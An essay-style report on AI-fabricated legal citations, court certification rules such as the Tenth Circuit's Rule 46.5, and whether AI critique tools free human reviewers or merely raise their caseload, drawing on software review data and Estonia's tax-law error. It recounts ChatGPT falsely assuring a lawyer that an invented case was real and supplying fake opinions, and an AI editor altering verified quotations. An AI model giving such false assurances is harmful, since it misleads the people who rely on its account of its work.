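The number of cases grew very quickly in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of 712 at the end of December, about 90% of them from that year. Charlotin was adding two or three cases a day in September and five or six by December. In May 2026 Liu and colleagues wrote that fabricated citations were still appearing in filings "at an accelerating rate". But Keckley's *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (2026) reported that the number of cases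 worldwide fell in the second and third quarters of 2026.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues plotted cumulative counts, which can't go down, and wrote before the second quarter ended. The running totals in the press suggest a plateau. heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* reported more than 1,300 cases in April, and The National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* reported more than 2,046 in September, 1,397 of them American. That works out to roughly 150 entries a month both before and after April. The totals are too coarse to confirm a fall, since Charlotin may add a decision weeks after a judge issues it.

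Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that Charlotin credits the decline to greater awareness and better models. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* offers some support for the second reason. It describes an analysis, not yet peer reviewed, in which new models almost never cited nonexistent academic sources.

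However, a database of court decisions includes only the errors that somebody noticed. If models now invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, the remaining errors are harder to notice. The National Law Review's *When the Robot Lies* gives the example of *Miller v. Colorado Department of Revenue*, decided on 30 September 2026, in which a man without a lawyer cited some real cases with the right names and numbers but misdescribed their contents. He described one decision as having the opposite outcome.

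### Rules about signatures

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the case that made the problem famous, included a machine check. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer for a passenger suing the airline, did his research with ChatGPT. He asked it whether one of the cases it had given him was real, and it wrongly answered that it was. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading the cases. When the court demanded copies, the lawyers filed opinions that ChatGPT had also made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" and fined the two men and their firm $5,000.

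Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whoever signs a paper in a federal trial court vouches, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims have a basis in "existing law" or in a serious argument for changing it. Castel punished the lawyers under this rule, and judges have disagreed since then about whether AI calls for a new one.

Some judges now require a separate statement about AI use. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, Judge Nina Wang's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* requires everyone who helped draft a filing to certify whether they used generative AI. If they did, they must also certify that the AI's language was "personally reviewed by the filer or another human" and that the citations refer to real cases. The order doesn't specify how to confirm that the cases exist, so a lawyer could probably rely on a database lookup for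 that. In April 2026 Wang rejected a litigant's argument that the order violates his freedom of speech, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026).

Critics doubt that such statements change anything. An article in The National Law Review argues that a lawyer who recklessly files unverified citations already violates Rule 11 and will not be deterred by one more form. The court also learns that a certificate is false only after the fake case is in the record. The article counts over 650 American instances in 2026, when many orders were already in force, but nobody knows how many there would have been without the orders.

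The article proposes that filers attach a copy of every case they cite, and that the electronic filing system reject any filing that is missing a copy. Its argument is that a fabricated case has no text to attach. But in *Mata*, ChatGPT supplied text for the fabricated cases as well as the citations. The system would have to check each citation against the court's own source of opinions, and even then it would accept real cases that the filer had misdescribed.

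#### The Fifth Circuit keeps its old rules

In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the US court of appeals for a region that includes Texas, proposed that filers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had reviewed the text it produced. In June 2024 the court dropped the proposal and reminded lawyers of their existing duties, warning that "I used AI" would be no excuse.

The court used those existing powers in February 2026, when it fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* for filing AI-written argument that she had not verified and for not being candid about it. BriefCatch later used the brief from that case to test its checker.

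The notice of June 2024 itself contained a citation error. For the duty to check filings, it cited Rule 6(b)(1)(B) of the appeal rules, which concerns forms in certain bankruptcy appeals. The court evidently meant Rule 46(b)(1)(B), on disciplining lawyers. A law firm reproduced the mistake in its commentary, another judge repeated it, and it stayed on the court's website for more than two years until Utsav Gupta, a master's student at Stanford, noticed it. There is no evidence that AI was involved. A lookup would have missed the error because Rule 6(b)(1)(B) exists, and the human readers who could have seen the mismatch evidently did not open the rule.

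#### The Tenth Circuit requires a human

The Tenth Circuit, based in Denver, took the opposite approach after a series of cases. In December 2025 it dismissed the appeal of a woman without a lawyer whose brief cited eleven fictitious cases. The court had ordered her to produce copies of the cases or explain herself, and she answered more than two weeks late, according to its ruling in *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025). In February 2026 it ordered a lawyer who was representing herself against an airline to pay the other side $1,000. In March it only warned another lawyer, who told Colorado Politics that he had used an AI research tool and "failed to adequately verify the results" (*10th Circuit warns lawyers after finding fake case in filing*, 2026).

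In September the court proposed a new Rule 46.5, and in November it became the first federal appeals court to adopt such a rule. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that whoever signs a filing certifies that a human has independently verified four things:

- the cited authorities exist;
- the quotations and citations are accurate;
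- each authority supports the proposition it is cited for;
- the paper complies with the relevant rules and ethical obligations.

If the signer has not met these terms, the court may treat the affected argument as abandoned, strike the filing, or end the appeal. It can sanction the signer, the client, or both.

The September proposal covered only documents prepared with generative AI. After receiving comments, the court extended the rule to every filing, and the rule's last sentence gives the certification the same force whether or not AI was used. This makes it unnecessary to decide whether using AI only to correct grammar would trigger the duty, a question raised in The National Law Review's *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards*.

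The table compares the main rules.

| Rule or order | What the signer vouches for | Does a person have to do the check? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Rule 11 | Legal claims have a basis in law, after reasonable inquiry | Not specified |
| Judge Wang's order | A human reviewed the AI's language, and the cited cases are real | Yes for the language, not specified for the citations |
| Texas Supreme Court (preliminary) | Citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Not specified |
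| Tenth Circuit Rule 46.5 | The four points above | Yes |

Baker Botts neither expressly bans nor expressly permits checking software. A ban would make little sense, because anyone who searches an online database to confirm that a case exists is already using software. A tool that finds the opinion and puts the cited page beside the sentence in the brief should be compatible with the rule, because the lawyer still decides whether the citation is correct. A lawyer who gets a report that 58 of 63 citations matched, and then reads only the other five, has not personally verified the 58. She might argue that she verified them by running the search, which is plausible for whether the cases exist but weak for whether they support her points. The court has not yet ruled on any of this.

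The word "independently" is also ambiguous. It could mean independent of the AI system that drafted the text, in which case a second program might count as part of the inquiry, or it could mean that the person must not rely on any program's verdict. *In re* (2025), an order by the Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel, hints at where its judges would draw the line by contrasting generative AI with "traditional legal databases curated by human beings".

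That distinction is already becoming less clear, because the companies behind the databases now sell AI drafting tools. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in *U.S. v. Farris*, decided in April, the Sixth Circuit found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, the AI assistant from Westlaw's owner.

### A check that came too early

A Maryland law firm filed false quotations despite doing its research in the approved way. According to The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings*, Judge Stephanie Gallagher ordered two partners at Quinn Patton to explain "rampant citation issues" in several briefs. The lawyers replied that they had researched the cases in Westlaw, and that a closed AI system had introduced the errors when they used it to edit the briefs. The firm has stopped using the tool on documents that contain case citations.

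If the lawyers' own account is right, a person checked the document and a machine then undid that check. An office can run the same risk without noticing, for example when an official verifies the footnotes and a colleague later asks an AI system to shorten the text. The check has to cover the version that goes out. Ordinary code can help by comparing the two versions and listing every quotation, number and reference that changed. Some judges have recognized the problem. Since July, filers before Judge Ernest Gonzalez in Texas must certify that they have independently verified anything created "or edited" with AI (Sawicki, 2026, *Texas Federal Judge Requires Confirmation Of AI Checks*).

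Corrections need checking too. In June, lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, replaced a brief that cited fake cases. The corrected brief contained more of them, according to *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (Masnick, 2026).

### When the approver is a judge

Certification rules bind the people who file court papers, but not judges. In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings with serious errors. In New Jersey, Julien Neals's opinion in a shareholder lawsuit contained invented quotations and misstated how other cases had ended. In Mississippi, Henry Wingate's order pausing a state law against diversity programmes named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that are not in the law. Lawyers in the cases pointed out the mistakes.

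Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges for an explanation and published their replies in October. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and against chambers policy. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search service, as a drafting assistant. Both said their drafts had gone onto the public docket before the usual review.

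On this account, neither judge trusted a machine's check in place of a person's. Both chambers had a human review process but issued the documents without completing it. Naming a responsible person does little good if the system lets an order go out before that person has finished reviewing it. Neals has since put his AI policy in writing. Wingate now has a second clerk review each draft independently and has staff attach printed copies of the cited cases, similar to the proposal to require lawyers to attach the cases they cite. The printouts make it easier for the judge to check the citations, but he still has to read them.

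Simple software could have caught part of the Mississippi error. A program could have compared the names in the order with the list of parties and the quoted words with the statute. It could also have blocked the posting of any order until a second person approved it.

The federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance on AI at the end of July 2025. The office cautioned judges against delegating core functions, such as deciding cases, to AI, and told court staff to review and independently verify all AI output. It left each court to write its own policy.

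### Courts that use checkers themselves

Courts that use BriefCatch's software can already get its citation checker, RealityCheck. Above the Law's *New Tool Catches AI Hallucinations In Legal Briefs* quotes the company's founder, Ross Guberman, who expects lawyers to check their citations more carefully once courts run filed briefs through the tool. This is a prediction, and courts that license the company's editing software may never run the checker. No court appears to have published how many filings it has checked by machine, how many flags were correct, or whether its staff found errors that the tool missed.

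Courts could use help checking citations. In 2025 a Texas judge, Marina Garcia Marmolejo, complained that her division had "scant resources to spare" for finding false ones. But automated checkers make mistakes too. RealityCheck labels each citation green, yellow or red, and a red label on a sound citation could lead a judge to accuse an honest lawyer. As the earlier calculation showed, when bad citations are rare, most flags may be false if the checker also judges whether each case supports the claim it is cited for. A clerk who trusts a green label won't open the case, and so may miss a bad citation.

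A court could reduce both risks by using only lookups to screen filings and having a clerk search a second database before anyone writes to the lawyer. It could also run the same screen on its own drafts, so that judges see how often it gives false alarms on work they know before they apply it to other people's.

Brent Britton, a lawyer who co-founded a rival checker called CiteSentinel, told *The Daily Record* that colleagues almost unanimously said they didn't need such a tool for their own briefs but would use it on their opponents'.

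### What the rules assume about people

All of these rules rest on the belief that people who must sign will check, and that they will find the errors when they do. *Coomer v. Lindell*, a defamation case about the 2020 presidential election, casts doubt on both. Before the trial, the defence filed a brief with nearly thirty defective citations. The lead lawyer, Christopher Kachouroff, admitted using AI and said he had left the citation checking to his co-counsel. Judge Wang fined each of them $3,000 and made Kachouroff's firm share responsibility for his fine.

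After the trial they filed another brief, which cited a trial court's ruling as a Tenth Circuit decision and for a point it does not support. Kachouroff said that this time he had checked the citations himself and had used no AI other than Westlaw. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell* (2026) quotes Wang's doubts that human error alone explained the mistake. Kachouroff's signature does not show whether he failed to check, despite a recent fine, or checked and missed a mistake that Wang considered obvious.

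The public record includes outright failures like this one but not successful checks, so court decisions can't show how well lawyers check in general. Adam Feldman's review of 100 recent American cases has the same limit. The Volokh Conspiracy's *After the Hallucination* (2026) summarises his finding that lawyers who promptly admitted an error were much less likely to suffer serious consequences, and that courts gave credit for steps such as mandatory review of primary sources. This is evidence of what judges reward after a mistake, but it doesn't show that mandatory review prevents further mistakes.

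In laboratory experiments, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave at the Wharton business school paid participants for correct answers and told them after each task whether they had been right. Scientific American reports that both measures reduced deference to faulty AI but neither eliminated it. A lawyer faces a larger penalty than a lost bonus but gets much less feedback, since she learns of a missed error only if somebody else finds it.

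The work is also slow. If a person needs ten minutes to find a case, compare the quotation and read enough to see whether it supports the point, 40 citations take almost seven hours. One brief that Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations, which would take about four working weeks. Under the Tenth Circuit's rule, a lawyer has to spend that time, cite fewer cases, or sign something untrue.

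Nobody seems to have measured whether a certification rule reduces errors, but researchers could do so when the Tenth Circuit's rule starts in January 2027. They could run the same lookup on every brief filed there and in a circuit without such a rule, for a period before that date and a period after, and have people confirm each citation that the lookup fails to find. Sanctions would be a poor measure, because a court that has just adopted a rule will probably look harder for errors and punish more of them. If 1% of briefs contain an invented case and the rule halves that share, detecting the change would take about 4,700 briefs in each period, by the sample-size formula used earlier. That may be more than one court receives in a year. Human readers could also check whether a random sample of citations support the claims they are cited for. This would take far fewer briefs if misdescribed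 cases are as common as judges now suggest, and it would test the part of the rule that software is least able to take over.

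## What happens when critique tools meet a real workload?

The Tenth Circuit's rule requires a person to verify every citation, no matter how many briefs she has to sign that week. An AI critic could find faults for her and leave her more time to think about the rest of the draft, but her office could also use the time saved to send her more drafts. Software companies have gone furthest with AI drafting and review, so their records are the best place to see which happens.

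### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 28 months of the company's logs, covering 802 developers. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go in. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and about 90% of them were attributed to AI in the company's own labels.

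The company also had more developers, so total pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, which doubled the load on each one. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

The table shows what happened to review. The last two columns apply the percentages to the growth in volume and are approximate.

| What a pull request received | Share before | Share in April 2026 | Number, for every 100 pull requests before | Number in April 2026 |
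|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI review | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more code than before, but the amount of code that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment. If the AI reviewer had given people more time to think, they should have commented more.

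Tired reviewers were not the only cause, because late in the period managers decided that some changes did not need a human reviewer, and the company began sending them through AI review and automatic approval. The reviewers who looked at AI-written code also seem to have taken it seriously. Compared with other changes of the same size by the same author in the same month, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval.

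Quality did not visibly decline. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures do not capture unnoticed defects or code that will be hard to maintain.

A steady error rate also means more errors when output grows. By the researchers' estimate, each developer made 1.8 times as many changes as before and undid 1.4 times as many. A programmer can often undo a bad change in minutes, but a ministry that has published a faulty grant notice may already have hundreds of applications that rely on it.

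The study has two main limits. AI drafting and AI review spread through the company over the same months, so nobody can tell how much of the change in human review came from the critic and how much from the much larger volume of code. The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limit on spending for the tools. However, outside researchers did the analysis, and the company only supplied the data.

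### Other evidence from software

Public code projects show a similar but weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the open-source projects of 224 organisations that work on AI. People consistently reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI throughout the period covered. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. The gap disappears when every contributor counts equally, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it.

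Contributors who run fleets of AI agents got a human review for fewer than 30% of their changes. In early 2024, before such agents were in use, the same contributors got one for only about 50%.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes written by a person with AI help went through without explicit review. Among these changes, developers who had written little of the project's code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than its core members. In an office, the reverse would make more sense, since a newcomer's AI-drafted paper probably needs more scrutiny than one from someone who knows the subject.

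None of these studies counted how often people act on an AI reviewer's comments. OpenAI's figure of 46% for changes written by Codex has not been confirmed by any outside researcher, and OpenAI builds both the drafter and the reviewer. The figure also covers only the comments the reviewer made. OpenAI's reviewer comments on about a third of changes, so the other two thirds get only whatever attention people still give them.

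### Estonia's missing tax

Parliaments have much less data than software companies, but Estonia has a useful example. In December 2025 its parliament, the Riigikogu, passed a bill to lower the tax on remote gambling in steps from 6% to 4%. The clause for 2026 mentioned only "skill games", so online casinos, which offer games of chance, owed nothing.

An error in an Estonian law exempted online casinos from paying tax in 2026. "Everyone read it," Annely Akkermann, the chair of the finance committee, told the public broadcaster, referring to the finance ministry's lawyers, the committee's staff, members of parliament and the president (ERR News, *Legislative error exempts Estonia's online casinos from paying tax in 2026*, 2026). The newsletter modparl, in *From Slip-Up to Solution*, puts the cost at about €2 million a month. Parliament has since corrected the law, according to SBC News' *Estonia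 adopts rapid-fire changes to fix iGaming tax loophole* (2026).

Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, gave the existing law and the amendment to Claude and Gemini and asked whether the texts contained inconsistencies. He says both found the problem immediately. But he already knew there was one, and he did not say how many sound laws the systems would have flagged if asked the same question.

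Ilves then spent a few hours building Apsakaleidja, or "mistake finder", which runs every draft bill on the parliament's website through an AI model. It looks for broken references, inconsistent terms, wrong arithmetic, impossible dates, and contradictions between a bill and its explanatory memorandum. ERR News' *Estonian prime minister recommends parliament use AI to check bills* reports that Prime Minister Kristen Michal urged parliament to adopt something like it. The justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, said in ERR's *Pakosta* that members of parliament already use AI to find errors. Neither announced an official procedure.

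No one has published measurements either. Ilves told modparl that officials had used the tool to correct slips in bills they were working on, but that some of its "high risk" flags are "very pedantic". The tool analyses only the draft bill, whereas Ilves had also given the chatbots the existing law. The tool could therefore miss the error that inspired it, unless the memorandum described the tax correctly and the tool detected the mismatch.

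Someone had caught the error before the vote. Pakosta said that a parliamentary official had pointed it out to the finance ministry, which then wrote it in again. Tanel Tein, the member of parliament who led the work on the bill, similarly said in ERR News' *Finance minister, Eesti 200 MP blame officials for online casino tax mixup* that a November correction had removed the words and that the version for the second reading restored them. The finance minister, Jürgen Ligi, blamed parliament instead. Ordinary software that compared the two versions would have exposed the change, as it would have at the law firm whose AI editor altered quotations.

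One person bore the consequences, much as one would expect from Ben Green's argument about human reviewers. According to ERR News' *Expert*, the head of the parliament's administration dismissed veteran official Piia Schultz, whom he accused of causing the error and making improper comments to a journalist.

Haste may explain the mistake better than the lack of a critique tool. Ligi said the bill had skipped the usual rounds of approval. Allar Jõks, a former justice chancellor, argued in ERR News' *Former justice chancellor* that the rush to pass coalition bills weakens every check on them. A government that adopts an AI critic without slowing down could come to rely on it as the only check. Pakosta's ministry is also preparing a remedy that needs no AI. Bills now give instructions such as replacing one word in one paragraph, and the ministry wants them to show the whole text before and after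 the change, with an explanation.

### Washington and Brussels

In the United States, AI has so far added to the work of the people who check bills. Moon (2026), in *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, reports that the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' proposals into legal text, is struggling with a large number of AI-drafted bills full of errors. The lawyers now need longer to correct such drafts than they would to write the bills themselves, according to Staunstrup (2026), in the Swedish article *"Skrämmande": Nu skriver AI amerikanska lagförslag, och de är fulla av fel*. Both articles rely on reporting by *Politico*.

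These are congressional staff's impressions, not measurements, but they show that a critic would help most if a member's office ran it before submitting a draft, because the lawyers would then receive fewer errors. If the lawyers ran it after the draft arrived, they would still receive the same errors, along with the critic's list of problems.

The European Parliament has concentrated on other risks. Its president, Roberta Metsola, told members in November not to rely on AI when drafting laws, and the Parliament is preparing new rules (Stanciuc 2026, *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*). Metsola accepts that AI can help draft amendments but says members must stay personally responsible for every decision (Kitson 2026, *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*).

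The Parliament is also building its own AI platform, mainly to stop members and staff from pasting confidential drafts into public chatbots, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in *Европарламент создаёт собственный ИИ, чтобы депутаты перестали писать законы в ChatGPT*, published on the Russian technology site iXBT. The article lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral, so staff could draft with one company's model and look for faults with another's, though checking drafts is not the platform's stated purpose.

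### Thirty minutes for a hundred pages

Suppose an official has 30 minutes to approve a 100-page draft, and the critic returns 20 critiques that take two minutes each to settle. Settling them all would take 40 minutes, so she runs out of time after the fifteenth without having read any of the draft. If she reads at two minutes a page, she can read one page fewer for each critique she settles.

| Critiques she settles | Minutes on critiques | Minutes left | Pages she can read |
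|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| 8 | 16 | 14 | 7 |
| 15 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| All 20 | 40 | 10 too few | 0 |

The first row favours the critic, because without one the official reads only 15 of the 100 pages. Suppose the draft has ten faults scattered evenly, she notices half the faults on the pages she reads, and 40% of the critiques are correct. Reading 15 pages would then turn up less than one fault on average, while checking 15 critiques would turn up six. If all faults were equally serious, she should spend the whole half hour on the list of critiques.

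Some faults are more serious than others, however. On these invented numbers, checking a critique is eight times as likely to reveal a fault as reading a page, so reading a page is worth her time only if a fault there would be more than eight times as harmful, or if faults are more common there. The page on who can apply for the money might meet that test, but a page of background would not. A sensible plan is to read the seven most important pages and then settle the eight most serious critiques.

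That leaves 12 critiques that nobody has looked at, and she is worse off than if the critic had never written them. Ilves joked about his own tool, "If the tool warns you and you ignore it, you have no excuse." If one of the 12 turns out to be right, the file will show that the office had a warning.

The office has to give somebody time to deal with those 12. A colleague could look up the doubtful references beforehand and attach the results, without deleting any critique. Or the office could give her an hour, which would be enough for the whole list and ten pages. If it does neither, she should send the draft back unsigned.

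### What an office can record

The company that He and colleagues studied judged its success by merged pull requests, which did not reflect the loss of human review. An office that counts only signed documents would also miss such a loss. A few other records would show whether its critique assistant gives people time to think or more documents to sign.

| Record | If approvers have more time to think | If they only have more to sign |
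|---|---|---|
| Drafts per approver, and minutes on each | Steady caseload, with more time on the main passages | Rising caseload and fewer minutes per draft |
| Critiques accepted and rejected | They reject most of the false critiques that the office plants | They accept false critiques about as often as real ones |
| Reasons given | Reasons refer to the source or the policy | Reasons are blank or repeat the critique |
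| Planted errors that the critic did not flag | They catch at least as many as before the critic arrived | They catch fewer |
| Errors found after sign-off | Fewer in total | More in total, even if the rate per document is flat |

The total in the last row matters because a larger caseload can cancel out the benefit of a better critic. Suppose an official signs five drafts a day and lets six faults through in each, for a total of 30. If the office installs a critic and doubles her caseload, she can let through at most three faults per draft without raising that total.

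The office should begin recording a few months before it installs the critic so that it has a baseline. The acceptance rate is the easiest number to collect, but it means little unless the office compares it with how often reviewers accept planted false critiques.

Planted errors need more care. Somebody has to keep a list of them, and the publishing system should block a document's release until the original text is restored. If an office planted one unflagged error a month for each of ten approvers, it could reliably detect a fall in the catch rate from 50% to about 32% from one year to the next, but it could easily miss a smaller fall.

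Errors found after sign-off are the most persuasive evidence of how well a critique tool works, but they take the longest to appear. Their number also depends on who is looking, and may rise just because opponents have started running critics on published documents. Alternatively, an independent reader could check a random sample of signed documents every quarter, taking as long as each one needs, and list every fault without seeing the critic's report.

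### What would settle the question

A large department could settle the question for its own documents with a trial that measures the effect of the critic separately from the effect of caseload. It would randomly assign teams to one of four groups, so that teams work with or without a critic and with or without a fixed limit on drafts per approver. All the teams would use the same drafter. After a year, independent readers would audit a sample of each team's signed documents, and the department would count how many planted errors the approvers had caught.

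If the teams with a critic and no limit on drafts kept roughly their old caseload and signed documents with fewer faults, the critic would have given approvers time to think. If their caseload rose and they caught fewer unflagged errors, while the teams with a critic and a limit did as well as before, the harm would come from the workload, and the department could prevent it by keeping the limit. But if approvers with a critic caught fewer unflagged errors even when their caseload was fixed, the critic itself would be making them less attentive, and a limit would not be enough.
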